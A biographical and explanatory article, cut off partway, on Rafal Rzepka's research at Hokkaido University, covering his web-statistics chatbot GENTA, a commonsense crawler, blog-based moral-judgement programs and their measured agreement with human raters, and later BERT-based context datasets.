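# Rafal Rzepka: from language processing to machine ethics at Hokkaido University

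## From Japanese linguistics to a first paper on machine ethics, 1993–2005

Rafal Rzepka (in Polish, Rafał Rzepka) is a Polish-born researcher in language technology and machine ethics at Hokkaido University in Sapporo, Japan. He joined the university's Language Media Laboratory as a doctoral student in 2001, has worked there ever since, and became an associate professor in 2024. He is known mainly for proposing that machines can learn to act safely from what very large numbers of ordinary people write about their experiences. In his newest paper, which Hokkaido University's *Rafal Rzepka* page lists for a workshop on 11 December 2026, he argues that AI agents in a population can develop different values when each has a different "experience".

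Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that analyses and produces human language. Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge that people seldom state, such as that diners pay after they eat or that a small child should not be left with a knife. Computers lack it unless someone finds a way to supply it. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take right and wrong into account when they act. Rzepka spent several years trying to give a conversation program common sense before he turned to machine ethics. His first paper on the subject, in 2005, reused the tools he had built for that program.

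### Education

Rzepka trained as a linguist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań from 1993 to 1999 and spent the academic year 1996–97 at Hokkaido University on a Japanese government scholarship. In *Promoted At Last* (2024), a post on his Hokkaido University blog, he dates his love of the place to 1996. According to his curriculum vitae at Hokkaido University, his master's degree was in Japanese linguistics and his thesis was on communication in Japanese online chat, where new uses of signs were changing the structure of the language. He used chat logs again two years later, as training material for his first program.

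From 1999 to 2001 he studied at Otaru University of Commerce, near Sapporo, on a second government scholarship. His subject was cognitive science according to his curriculum vitae, but cybersociology according to a short biography at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, where he was later a visiting researcher. In April 2001 he began his doctorate in engineering at Hokkaido University. Michal Ptaszynski, later one of his closest collaborators, followed much the same path from Poznań to a Hokkaido doctorate a few years after him.

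Rzepka, a linguist in an engineering school, writes on his profile at researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, that the question of how the mind works drew him into artificial intelligence. Coming from linguistics and cognitive science, he says, he has little interest in optimising existing algorithms. He would rather combine existing approaches to work on problems that have been open since the field began, and he names acquiring commonsense knowledge, understanding language and making ethical decisions. His early systems reflect this preference. Their components are simple, often only counting words on web pages, but he had ambitious aims for the counts.

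Rzepka received his doctorate in March 2004 for *Commonsensical and Emotional Knowledge Retrieval from the Internet Resources*. His supervisor, at least by the end, was almost certainly Kenji Araki, a professor in the Language Media Laboratory. Araki was the chief examiner, a role that normally falls to the supervisor in Japanese universities. Koji Tochinai, the third name on most of Rzepka's papers from 2001 to 2003, did not sit on the committee. Tochinai was a professor at Hokkaido University in 1999 but had moved to Hokkai-Gakuen University, also in Sapporo, by 2002, according to KAKEN, the database of Japanese public research grants.

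Rzepka most likely graduated from Hokkaido University's Graduate School of Engineering just before its information-science divisions closed. The university's *History* page dates their closure and the founding of the Graduate School of Information Science and Technology to 2004, and the Japanese academic year ends in March. Rzepka started work at the new school as an assistant in April. His publications from 2004 onwards carry its address, so readers could easily mistake it for the school that awarded his degree.

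### GENTA and the average internet user

The doctoral project was a conversation program called GENTA, short for "GENeral belief reTrieving Agent" and also a Japanese man's name. A program that chats about anything needs something like a personality, since otherwise it has no likes or opinions to talk about, and Rzepka did not want to write one by hand. Rzepka and Araki recalled in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (2005) that they first planned to calculate the average personality of Japanese internet users, which they nicknamed "Mr. Internet". If most users wore jeans and T-shirts, Mr. Internet did too, and he liked beer because most Japanese people did. The task was much harder than they had expected, and they applied the statistical methods to smaller problems.

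Rzepka also had a philosophical motive. His thesis responded to a familiar objection to artificial intelligence, that a program only ever copies the mind of its programmer. He suggested letting the program take its choices from society at large, through the internet, so that no single person would have made them in advance. The programmer would then be unable to predict the program's behaviour, though it would not be random.

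Earlier attempts to give computers common sense had failed because they needed so much data. The growth of the internet helped by supplying text that nobody had to type in. Marcin Skowron, who graduated from the laboratory in the 2005 academic year, remembers in Hokkaido University's *Outline of the Laboratory of Language Media* how fast the amount of online text was growing when he arrived.

In *Ideas for the Web-Based Affective Processing* (2003), Rzepka and Araki described a GENTA conversation in some detail. The program assumed almost nothing about its partner, not even age, sex or native language. After greetings it waited for a first remark, and if none came it opened with material it had learned from earlier chats. It then picked out likely keywords and searched the web for the whole remark and for its grammatical parts, looking especially for opinions that expressed feeling. It used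 what it found as its "own" opinion, then chose a topic and a suitable type of reply.

Two numbers steered these choices. Usualness measured how frequent an expression was. Rzepka took the idea loosely from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a rare message carries more information than a common one, and GENTA accordingly treated the rarest keyword as the most interesting thing to talk about. Positiveness measured how people felt about something. The program counted how often web pages paired the expression with words for liking, loving, disliking and hating, and combined the four counts:

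Positiveness = (disliked + 1.3 × hated) / (liked + 1.3 × loved)

The factor of 1.3 gives the stronger words more weight. Suppose, with invented counts, that a search for "beer" finds 900 pages with "liked", 100 with "loved", 300 with "disliked" and 50 with "hated". The top line is 300 + 1.3 × 50 = 365, the bottom line is 900 + 1.3 × 100 = 1,030, and the result is about 0.354. Without the factor it would be 0.350, so the factor matters only when the stronger words are heavily on one side.

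The printed formula has the negative counts on top, so a low value means that people like the thing. But in the text of both the 2003 and 2005 papers, a low Positiveness means dislike, and the 2003 paper's scale for the outcome runs from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Somebody probably swapped the top and bottom of the fraction when writing it out, and the error then carried over from one paper to the next. With the positive counts on top, the invented beer example scores about 2.8. Neither paper gives the rule for converting such a ratio into one of the five grades.

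The measure could detect distinctions that a plain word list would miss. It rated beer as positive, cold beer as very positive and warm beer as negative, although nobody had given the program any information about temperature. It could also mislead. Most people who write web pages appeared to like rain, but Rzepka and Araki conceded that this does not mean most people do. They accepted the result because a program that says it likes rain still makes sense in conversation.

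Results with GENTA itself were modest. In one test, the program followed a chat, calculated the Positiveness of what one speaker had said and predicted the type of reply. By the eighth turn it was already applying rules it had learned, but only 37.5% of the dialogue acts it chose (roughly, types of reply) matched the human user's choices. A human judge found 81.25% of the rest natural. The second figure is more useful for judging a conversation program, since there is seldom only one right reply, though naturalness is an easy standard to meet. The thesis reports that the system correctly predicted the Usualness and Positiveness of the next utterance about 30% of the time, and concludes that GENTA needed a deeper analysis of language before it could hold a conversation.

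### Bacterium Lingualis

The deeper analysis was to come from Bacterium Lingualis, a web crawler (a program that visits web pages and collects their contents). Rzepka modelled it, half seriously, on a microbe feeding in an environment made of language. It had a search engine as a "flagellum" for moving through text, "receptors" that calculated Positiveness, and a memory. Rzepka reasoned that people acquire common sense through the repetition of small events, so he wanted to collect the many similar entries about ordinary days that other researchers discarded as useless. For the first experiments, the team gathered nearly three million pages from Japanese addresses. Filtering left about 2.09 million documents, some 20 gigabytes of text.

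Japanese suited the method because of its particles, short words that follow a noun and mark its role in the sentence. *Sapporo-ni* means "to Sapporo", *Sapporo-de* "in Sapporo" and *Sapporo-kara* "from Sapporo". The crawler first counted which particles most often followed "Sapporo" on the web, and found *ni* (about 94,000 hits), *de* (about 80,000) and *kara* (41,700). Those three particles became the name of a category, NI-DE-KARA, which is typical of places. The crawler then built a chain by finding the words that most often came after each combination, then the words after those. Finally, it replaced "Sapporo" with other nouns from the same category and checked whether the new chain also occurred on the web. If it did, the crawler stored the chain as a general pattern for places.

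Rzepka deliberately left the naming of categories to the program. He wanted it to group things first and label them afterwards, as children call animals "dog" and "cat" long before they learn the word "animal". The resulting labels were hard for people to read. In *Toward Fully Automatic Categorization for Commonsense Processing* (2004), Rzepka, Itoh and Araki sorted 18,673 common nouns by this method and produced categories such as WGDNTKMY, the initials of eight particles in order of frequency. Many of the groups had no visible logic, and they acknowledged that the usefulness of the labels remained unconfirmed. When the team added verbs to the method, most of the nouns in a group of places fit (a kiosk, a department store, a cave), but the group also included "feelings", "proposal" and "thallium".

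Rzepka needed three further functions of the crawler for his later work on ethics. One was the retrieval of scripts, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's term from the 1970s for the stereotyped sequences of actions that people remember, such as entering a restaurant, ordering, eating and paying. Schank and Abelson described scripts by hand. Bacterium Lingualis looked for them using grammar, since a Japanese verb in its *-te* form links one action to the next, as in "eat and then pay". The program collected pairs of verbs linked in this way, attached the nouns that most often went with each verb, and discarded those that did not fit. "Bank", for instance, often goes with paying but seldom with eating, so it was dropped from the restaurant script. A search took 49 seconds on average, and by the time of the 2004 paper the team had checked only three settings: restaurants, hotels and department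 stores.

The program retrieved causes in much the same way but relied on the Japanese forms that mean "if". When it did not find a whole script on the web, it could try to assemble one from individual links of cause and effect.

Exceptions were another problem, because a general Positiveness score hides them. Most people enjoy sweets, but to the mother of a small child they may mean ruined teeth. So the crawler searched for the circumstances in which a judgement changed. Rzepka and Araki tested this on five words that most of their student judges found neutral. For *fun'iki* (mood or atmosphere), the program found a good case, the calm atmosphere of a little bar, and a bad one, the irritation before a game. It did worse for *kumiawase* (combination). Its example of a good combination was two people who cannot eat garlic, and for a bad one it found only "hero and heroine", without a reason.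 In the same study, ten students rated 90 words that the system had picked because their associations on the web were clearly good or bad, and found 36.3% of the words neutral.

Rzepka contrasted this approach with the large hand-built collections of commonsense knowledge. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project employed specialists to enter facts, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had volunteers type them in over the internet. Rzepka and colleagues thought the job was too big to do by hand, partly because common sense is so natural to us that we can hardly think about it. This could also be a problem for a crawler, which can count only what somebody has written down, since people may rarely write about things they hardly think about. Diaries and chat logs help because people there describe ordinary days for their own sake, but what they usually mention still differs from what usually happens.

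The 2003 paper also assumed that a program could recognise, judge and reason from words alone, without sight or touch. Rzepka now casts doubt on that assumption, writing on Hokkaido University's *Research Interests* page that we understand text because we also see, feel and sense the world around us.

### The household robot and the 2005 paper

The team came to consider safety through its work on household robots. By 2003 it had begun to build a commonsense engine for one on a platform called Open Pino. In preliminary simulations the robot could guess which action to choose and which tool to use, and it once asked for a "magic sponge" because internet users recommended it. But a robot that acts can do damage in ways that a chat program cannot. Rzepka and Araki imagined a robot with orders to keep the kitchen table clean. If it finds a rotten apple, throwing it away helps the owner, but if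 the apple is fresh, the owner will be annoyed. If it finds a knife on the table and a child nearby, it has no time to ask what to do. They argued that the robot need not have feelings but must be able to foresee the feelings its actions will cause. They called this a "safety valve" and expected averaged opinion to supply it, since a program that checks the general view will not store "killing is good" as a fact.

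Two years later Rzepka and Araki took the idea to the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, a meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In their three-page paper, *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, they acknowledged that they had never before discussed their ideas with people in the field. They had only recently read Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, and found that they had been using old theories without knowing it. Their clearest debt is to Bentham, who held that pleasure and pain govern what we do. But a philosopher's principle did not show them how to program a kitchen robot. Even Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, assume that the robot knows what "harm" means. Rzepka and Araki wanted a way to calculate what harms whom, in which situations, and why the robot should do something about it.

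Their answer reused the parts of GENTA. The robot uses Positiveness to tell good from bad, and Usualness, which had helped the chat program find interesting topics, to tell correct from wrong. If a combination of words does not occur on the web, the robot treats the situation as abnormal; otherwise it carries on as before. It uses scripts to work out the consequences of an act. Stealing and killing score badly by themselves, whereas "escaping" is neutral unless it is part of a robbery script, where it becomes negative. Because the counts come from Japanese pages, the norms are Japanese too. They had already found that behaviour obvious to Chinese people, such as washing one's face after watching television, can be very rare in Japan.

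The Good Feeling Pursuit Hypothesis ranks above these measures and is the only rule that the programmers put in themselves. It holds that people do everything in order to feel good. If Positiveness falls, or something threatens to lower it, the robot should act. When its owner says that he is cold, for example, the robot works out whether being cold is a bad state for him, looks up what people usually do about it, compares those actions with what it can do itself and with what is in the room, and proposes one. If the owner is present, he can accept or refuse. Common sense has to work as a safety valve only when the robot is alone or with small children and has to decide for itself.

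The system had not yet been run as a whole. Rzepka and Araki planned to simulate it that year with a robot in a small virtual flat that knew only the furniture and its own simple movements. The first tests were to cover the owner being out, a fire, and intruders who behaved in different ways. They foresaw that a robot that copied most people might take fright and do nothing when a burglar came in. If it hurt the burglar, they asked, could he sue the owner, the programmer, or the majority whose habits had decided the action? Earlier experiments suggested to them that the robot would call the emergency number.

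They also hoped that the frequency of topics on the web would keep such a machine to everyday matters. By their count, the web held about 40.9 times more information on what to do about a cut finger than on what to do when one rules the world, so a program could ignore any possibility that fell below a certain frequency. This is ingenious, but rarity is a poor guide to importance. A gas leak is also much rarer than a cut finger, and a robot that ignored it for that reason would fail its owner in an emergency.

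They most wanted to convey to the symposium a comparison between ethics and language. People learn to speak without studying grammar, and most behave ethically without studying ethics, so a robot might learn to choose actions as most members of a culture do, without philosophers' generalisations. This is plausible as an account of how people learn, but weaker as an account of what makes an action right. A construction is correct in a language because nearly all its speakers use it, but whole societies have accepted slavery, and few people now would say that their agreement made it right.

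Rzepka and Araki wrote that the assumption that the majority is always correct might not be perfect, but that they would keep it for as long as it worked. Their example was the height of Mount Everest. Few people know the figure from the latest satellite measurements, so the common belief is wrong, but the error is harmless because it does not affect anybody's everyday life. In his thesis a year earlier, Rzepka had gone further and counted such errors in the program's favour, as a sign that it resembled a human. That is reasonable for a talking program, since a companion who shares our misconceptions may be better company. But the Everest example is too easy a test for a robot that acts on its beliefs, because hardly anyone uses that fact. The errors that matter in ethics are beliefs people act on every day, for instance about who deserves help or punishment.

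Rzepka and Araki deliberately left questions open at the end of the paper. They doubted whether machines should obey general rules decided by a few people, and asked, "wouldn't it be safer to have machines imitating millions not few?" Imitating millions may be safer because a rule-writer's blind spot passes into every machine that follows the rule, while one person's cruelty or eccentricity hardly affects an average over millions. But averaging does not remove a prejudice that the millions share. Rzepka and Araki called their proposal "democracy-depended algorithms" and invited the symposium to argue about it.

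## Collaborators and experiments on judging acts from Japanese blogs, 2006–2016

In 2005 Rzepka had a proposal and some of the parts, but no working program that could tell right from wrong. Over the next ten years he and his colleagues built one and compared its judgments with those of Japanese students. He held a junior post at the time. According to researchmap, he rose from assistant to assistant professor in April 2007. His own page at Hokkaido University dates the assistant professorship from 2004, where it overlaps with the earlier post. Japan reformed its academic ranks in April 2007, so only his title may have changed.

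### Grants and collaborators

A Nissan grant of about $10,400 in 2006–07 paid for a talking toy with common sense, but for several years the reviewers of KAKENHI, Japan's main public system of competitive research grants, rejected Rzepka's applications on machine ethics. In 2012 they approved one, worth about $32,450 over two years. In a 2012 blog post, *First Machine Ethics grant in Japan?*, he wondered whether the Japanese in his earlier applications had been too bad. The topic had also had some publicity by then, as an article in *Scientific American* had mentioned his approach and NHK, Japan's national broadcaster, had shown a simple, fast version of his moral judgement program. He had worked on that version while visiting Stanford University's Center for the Study of Language and Information in February and March 2011. He spent February and March 2013 in behavioural studies at Monash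 University in Australia.

Kenji Araki co-wrote nearly all the papers on the subject and presented the program on NHK. Michal Ptaszynski contributed emotion analysis and, later, the text that the program searched. He finished his master's degree in Poznań in 2006, spent part of 2007 at Otaru and received his Hokkaido doctorate in September 2010, according to his *Profile / CV*. He then worked at Hokkai-Gakuen University and, from 2012, at Kitami Institute of Technology in eastern Hokkaido. Ptaszynski, Rzepka and colleagues found that no large collection of Japanese text had been annotated for emotion, so they annotated about 5.5 billion words from the blog service Ameba. Pawel Dybala co-wrote the work on the blog collection and several of the emotion papers.

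Radoslaw Komuda joined from the theology faculty of Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, and worked on how a psychological theory of moral development could guide a machine. Fumito Masui, a computer scientist at Kitami, co-wrote the first plan for the moral judgement program and shared two KAKENHI grants with Rzepka. One of them, about $50,200 for 2012–2015, was larger than the ethics grant and was for detecting harmful expressions by their reputation, emotion and ethics. Ptaszynski lists a cyberbullying project with the same dates and the same three elements, which is almost certainly the same grant with its title translated differently.

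Members of the group also met at workshops that Rzepka helped to organise. LaCATODA, on dialogue agents, began in 2010, and a series on emotions, decisions and opinions began in 2015. In 2016 Araki, Rzepka, Ptaszynski and Dybala published a book in Japanese on their shared subjects, *AI with Empathy: language, emotions, ethics, humor, common sense*.

### From Bentham's calculus to two word lists

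In *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances by Using Web Resources*, Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009) returned to the 2005 idea that machines might learn ethics as people do, without philosophers. Taking children as their model, they planned a program that would first gather information on what most people do and feel, and form rules afterwards. They wanted to put it into a toy that would listen to children and advise them. In the abstract *Bacteria Lingualis in The Knowledge Soup*, Rzepka, Komuda and Araki (2009) stated the presumption behind this approach, that most people follow the Golden Rule and treat others as they would like to be treated.

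The program took an actor, an action and an object. To classify the actor, it counted web hits for "A has lied", which suggests a person, and for "to keep A", which suggests a pet. This worked for 90% of animals but only 60% of humans. It then searched for expressions of permission and prohibition, and for feelings people reported after the act.

To turn these findings into a degree of right or wrong, Rzepka and colleagues chose Bentham's felicific calculus, an eighteenth-century scheme for adding up the pleasure and pain an act causes. Bentham listed seven things to estimate: how intense the feeling is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it comes, how likely it is to lead to more of the same (fecundity), how unlikely it is to lead to its opposite (purity), and how many people it affects. The team began with fecundity and purity, which a count of good and bad consequences can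 roughly represent.

Progress on the rest of Bentham's list was slow. Four years later, in *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki could add half a point for a word like "very", subtract half a point for "a bit", and convert expressions of time into days. They had also collected words for how soon a consequence follows, but did not use them because they could not agree on how this should affect the score. Bentham's list does not say how much weight to give each item, and they could not work that out from the web.

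Meanwhile Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010) had built a simpler system, described in *Machine Moral Development*. Their agent added five endings meaning roughly "because" or "if" to the verb of an act, searched for each phrase on Yahoo Japan, and counted words from two lists in the results. The first list, an emotion lexicon, came from Akira Nakamura's dictionary of Japanese emotive expressions, which sorts them into ten categories of feeling. The second, a consequence lexicon, contained 134 expressions for social outcomes. It drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children first judge an act by the punishment or reward it brings and only later by social approval, law and principle. The list therefore paired praise with reprimands, awards with penalties, approval with disapproval, legal with illegal, and forgivable with unforgivable.

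The agent found 97 emotional expressions for "someone has killed a man", including 32 of fear, 16 of excitement and 15 of sadness. It found only five for "killing 3 people", including two of anger and one of joy. Komuda and colleagues guessed that the joy came from something like a game review, since in a game it is better to shoot three enemies than two.

That is a likely explanation, but games cannot account for all the odd results. The most common emotion for "being deceived" was joy, with 25 of 61 hits, and the agent estimated that the social consequence of eating beef was punishment. The agent counted words that appeared near an act, and these did not necessarily describe what the act led to. The team called many of the results promising but had not measured them against human judgement. They had asked men aged 20 to 35 to judge twelve other situations, and all the respondents agreed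 in only about 11% of the answers.

### Searching the blogs

Yahoo limited the number of searches and was too slow for a program that had to hold a conversation. By 2012 Rzepka and Araki had moved to the Ameba blogs, which they could search on their own computer. The blogs contained far less text than the web, so they had to loosen the search to find anything. The fast version cut each verb to its stem and dropped the "if" endings.

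Three years later, *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners* (Rzepka and Araki, 2015) described the fullest version of the program, which brought back the "if" forms. Given an act such as "stealing a car", the program splits the phrase into noun, particle and verb and puts the verb into 15 forms that mean "if" or "when" someone steals a car. It searches the blogs for each form, takes up to 100 snippets, and discards very short or very long sentences. In the remaining sentences, it counts good and bad words from the two lexicons, which by then held 258 keywords in total.

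The program counts a keyword only if it comes after the act. If a blogger writes that a man was unhappy until he married a nice girl, his unhappiness should not count against the marriage. The program also ignores sentences that negate the keyword, and counts a sentence only once if the same blog entry repeats it.

The program then calls the act good if more than two thirds of the keywords are positive, bad if fewer than one third are, and ambiguous otherwise. Suppose, with invented counts, that it finds 30 keywords for stealing a car. If 8 are positive (27%) and 22 negative, the program calls the act bad, but if 12 are positive (40%) and 18 negative, it calls it ambiguous. Each judgement took 4.38 seconds on average.

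### How often the program agreed with people

For comparison, seven Japanese students, six men and one woman aged 22 to 29, rated 68 acts on a scale from −5 (most immoral) to +5 (most moral). The acts came from applied ethics textbooks, with milder counterparts added, such as "eating a cow" for "killing a cow". Acts with an average below −2.5 were classed as bad, those above +2.5 as good, and the rest as ambiguous. The students directly contradicted one another on only two acts, taking revenge and going to a love hotel. The counts differ slightly between papers. *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment Based on Moral Stages Theory* (Rzepka and Araki, 2012) gives 72 acts, while *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment* (Komuda, Rzepka and Araki, 2013) gives 69 acts and nine raters.

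The best-known result is that the fast version of the program agreed with people 77.8% of the time, as Rzepka and Araki reported in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (2014). The result surprised Rzepka, who wrote in *Ethics without semantics* (2012) that he had never taken that version seriously because it was "only scratching the surface of meaning".

But Rzepka and Araki later gave the 2012 system an F-score of only 0.467. The F-score combines two measures. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right. Recall is the share of cases that it manages to find, which in these experiments seems to mean the acts for which the blogs yielded enough to judge. The formula is:

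F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two figures are consistent if 77.8% is the precision and the recall was low. The 2012 report supports this. Accuracy in that report was 77% with a shortened emotion lexicon, 70.3% with the consequence lexicon and 40.7% with Nakamura's full dictionary, which contains many archaic literary words. These percentages match 21, 19 and 11 correct answers out of 27. If the program found something to judge in only 27 of 69 acts, its recall was 39%, and with a precision of 77.8% its F-score would be 0.52, the same as Komuda, Rzepka and Araki reported for the blog version in 2013. The lower figure of 0.467 implies a recall of about a third at the same precision.

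The program probably agreed with the students on about 21 acts, disagreed to some degree on six, and gave no judgment on the other 40 or so. "77.8% agreement" gives a much better impression than these counts do, and the 2014 paper quoted it without the recall. The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because the list included a lot of killing, stealing and kidnapping, and a program that called every act bad might also have scored fairly well.

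The 2015 test scored mistakes by severity. It gave a full point when the program and the students agreed, half a point when only one of them said "ambiguous", and nothing for an explicit error, in which one called an act good and the other called it bad. On the same 68 acts and with the same threshold, the new version cut explicit errors from six to two, while the F-score fell from 0.467 to 0.445. This is a good trade for a machine meant to be safe, since calling a bad act good is much worse than being unsure about it. The numbers are small, though. The new version corrected all six old errors, at least partly, but made two new ones.

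One of the new errors was "preventing conception", on which the students and the program gave opposite judgments. The program had matched the words correctly and counted real experiences, but most of the bloggers who described the consequences were writing about their cats and dogs. More text would not necessarily help, because it might only add more posts about pets. The program needs to identify who does the act and to whom. It would also have to weigh how much each party matters, and Rzepka and Araki thought that a simple division into humans, animals and objects would be too crude for this.

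The other was "preventing a war". Few blogs mentioned it, and one that did said it was not enough to tell children that war is a misery and a tragedy. Those two negative words were enough to change the result. Rzepka had expected some of this trouble. In his report on the ethics grant, which KAKEN publishes, he admitted that the plan had been partly too optimistic, because statistics could not show who did what, when and how. Software that labels these roles had so far helped less than he had hoped.

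Komuda, Rzepka and Araki accepted low recall in exchange for precision, arguing that in conversation it is more natural for a program to ignore an immoral remark than to misjudge a harmless one. That is true of a chat program, but the grant report also promised a safety device that would refuse to hand a child a knife or a lighter, and a robot that cannot judge most acts would be a poor safeguard. Even in 2015, none of the sentences that the program found for "killing a president" contained a keyword.

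### Descriptive ethics and the credibility of the crowd

Most researchers in machine ethics started from normative ethics, theories of what people should judge right. Rzepka preferred to start from "how things are" (Rzepka, 2013), the approach of descriptive ethics, which studies what people do judge right. The phrase comes from the abstract of *Toward a Moral Judgement Algorithm Based on the Experiences of a Crowd*, a talk at the University of Otago in New Zealand.

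Komuda, Rzepka and Araki gave the fullest defence of this choice. They complained that philosophers' theories seldom came with anything an engineer could build, again using Asimov's laws as the example. They also thought that Socrates' idea that to know what is right is to be righteous might fit machines, which have no selfishness to overcome. It describes people badly, since they often know what is right and act selfishly anyway. Differences between cultures did not discourage the researchers. They argued that every major religion and philosophical system yields "do not kill", though for different reasons.

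This is a fair complaint against theories that nobody can program, but a weaker argument for using majority opinion as the standard, because "do not kill" is an easy case. People most want guidance on questions that divide opinion, such as abortion, and there the program can at best report that people disagree.

Others challenged Rzepka at a congress in July 2012, and he recorded the exchanges in *Challenges* (2012). Paul Oppenheimer doubted that most people stay moral online. Rzepka answered that there were too few trolls to affect his counts, and cited the agreement of almost 80%. Paul Bello objected that people constantly give in to temptation, and eat, drink and smoke too much. Rzepka replied that this was bad only if it affected others and the majority described it as bad. His reply answers Bello by narrowing what counts as wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the rule that Rzepka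 and Araki gave their agent in 2015, which was always to try to increase the user's well-being within common sense. An agent following that rule should take into account how much its user smokes.

In 2014, Rzepka and Araki questioned the crowd's credibility. Japanese bloggers are usually anonymous and seem to write openly, but their average opinion may not match that of society as a whole. Crowds can also fall for mass delusions such as conspiracy theories. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* popularised the idea that the combined judgement of many people can beat that of individuals, but he had warned that this fails when a charismatic person influences the group. Rzepka and Araki replied that blogs and the internet were the largest source they had. They also planned to check the crowd's beliefs against highly cited research papers, and to compare blogs in several languages so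 that one culture could correct another. They thought the crowd was enough for vacuum cleaners, phones and cars, because most people judge others correctly even when they are wrong about why.

Research papers can correct a crowd that is wrong about vaccines, but they are much less useful when the crowd is wrong about whom it may treat badly, because that is seldom a factual error. Rzepka and Araki also hoped that such machines would become fairer judges than the average human. Their tests could not have detected this, because they counted every departure from the students' average as an error, even when the program was right and the students were wrong.

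The other objection they raised was that a program without a body has never seen or felt anything it reads about. They answered that a blind person can reason about red traffic lights and a deaf person knows that loud noise causes trouble. They added that much of what anybody knows comes second-hand from conversation, books or television. But a blind person can still use other senses to check what people say, and the program has none. Rzepka and Araki saw text as a stopgap until sensors improved, and Rzepka, Krawczyk and Araki (2015) developed the idea in *Replacing Sensors with Text Occurrences for Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*. In their other paper that year, they warned that in the meantime a robot that cannot see well might believe a malicious person who told it that the baby in the cradle was an old doll and should be thrown away.

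## Other languages, new datasets and doubts about language models, 2017–2023

The blog program worked only in Japanese and lacked context. For example, it judged contraception by posts about cats and dogs. From 2017 to 2022 Rzepka worked on both problems with a KAKENHI grant of about $40,000. According to its title, the grant was meant to produce data for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what people do and infers what they want. In his final report, *Development of a System for Collecting Context Data*, Rzepka (2022) wrote that he hoped to collect data that could partly replace a human teacher.

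Rzepka was a visiting fellow at the Australian National University's centre for the study of language from January to September 2017. Hokkaido University also lists him as a visiting scientist at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project of RIKEN, Japan's national research institute, until 2020, and as a visiting researcher at the Digital Media Research Centre of Queensland University of Technology. Since 2014 he had helped to run the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) special interest group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He joined the society's ethics committee in 2021 and was a director from 2021 to 2023.

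### Casuistry and the question of shared morality

Rzepka and Araki (2017), in *What People Say?*, connected their web method with casuistry, the practice of judging a new case by comparing it with known ones. If a man takes a stranger's car to drive an injured child to hospital, a casuist asks whether this is more like ordinary car theft or like breaking a window to get someone out of a fire. Casuistry needs no general theory of right and wrong, which suited Rzepka, and the web holds more cases than any casuist could remember. The difficult part is comparing the cases. The posts about cats and dogs did describe preventing conception, but a casuist would have seen at once that they were the wrong cases to compare.

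It is also unclear whether cases from one country can settle a question in another. In June 2018 Rzepka, Li and Araki presented *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* at JSAI's annual conference. They had begun to extend the Japanese program to English and Chinese, and discussed whether an AGI could acquire universal ethical rules in this way. According to Rzepka's final report, the English and Chinese versions each agreed with human judges more than 65% of the time, compared with 85% for Japanese. None of the new versions used sophisticated language processing.

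The trials suggest that the method can still recover some of what people think when it is moved to another language. They provide little evidence about whether the three cultures share a morality, because each percentage measures a program's agreement with its judges, not agreement between cultures. If Chinese bloggers and judges approved of an act that English-speaking bloggers and judges condemned, both programs would be right and both scores would rise. The lower scores aren't evidence of moral difference either, since poorer word lists or less suitable texts would also produce them. A test of shared morality would have to compare verdicts on the same acts across languages. It would certainly find some differences. For example, Takeshita and Rzepka (2026), introducing their later Japanese dataset JETHICS, mention that a kiss on the cheek is an acceptable greeting in many Western cultures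 but not in Japan.

Rzepka and colleagues ended by inviting Japanese AGI researchers to discuss which values, such as tolerance, a machine with human-level intelligence should adopt. Tolerance is an awkward value for a program that follows the majority, because it is largely about how to treat people the majority dislikes.

By 2022 Rzepka thought researchers could compare cultures by prompting multilingual language models instead of collecting a body of text in each language, as he had done. But a model that has blended many cultures in training may give much the same answer in every language, and a researcher could mistake this for agreement among the people who speak them.

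### BERT, wrestlers and dungeons

Rzepka first tried to supply the missing context automatically. With Sho Takishita and Araki, he represented words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar ways had similar lists, and used these similarities to link events into chains and add likely places. The next method used BERT, a language model trained to predict words hidden in a text. If the researchers hid the actor or the place in a sentence about hitting someone, BERT would generate words to fill the gap. They then filtered these words using a large collection of web text and JUMAN, a program that analyses Japanese words and sorts them into categories. Human evaluators and the system both scored how unethical each version was.

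The two sets of scores agreed fairly well for some of the examples, but the contexts were odd. BERT tended to propose wrestlers as the people who hit and dungeons as the place, which Rzepka attributed to its knowledge coming from the web. The sentences were not exactly wrong, since wrestlers do hit people, but a household robot is much more likely to encounter a child hitting a sibling in the kitchen, which people seldom think worth writing about. Although BERT was a better model, it had the same trouble with common sense that the crawler had had fifteen years earlier.

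Katsumata, Takeshita and colleagues, including Rzepka, listed other faults in the experiment in *Construction of a Dataset for Predicting Context-Dependent Changes in Danger* (2022). It had produced only 50 sentences, all about hitting, and people often disagree about whether an act is morally right. The team therefore asked about danger instead of morality, and paid people to write the sentences.

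Rzepka's project aimed partly to learn which moral judgements cultures share, and he had planned to gather material in several languages through brainstorming. The COVID-19 pandemic led him instead to use crowdworkers in Japan, who were paid to do small tasks online, so the project ended with data from one country.

### How the danger and story datasets were made

Katsumata and colleagues defined danger as the possibility of physical or mental pain or injury to someone in the situation. In their example, a boxer punching someone in the face is more dangerous in a pub than in the ring. They chose 25 verbs that could describe either safe or dangerous acts, such as "hit", "cut", "throw" and "eat", and gave each verb five common subjects, such as "father" or "child".

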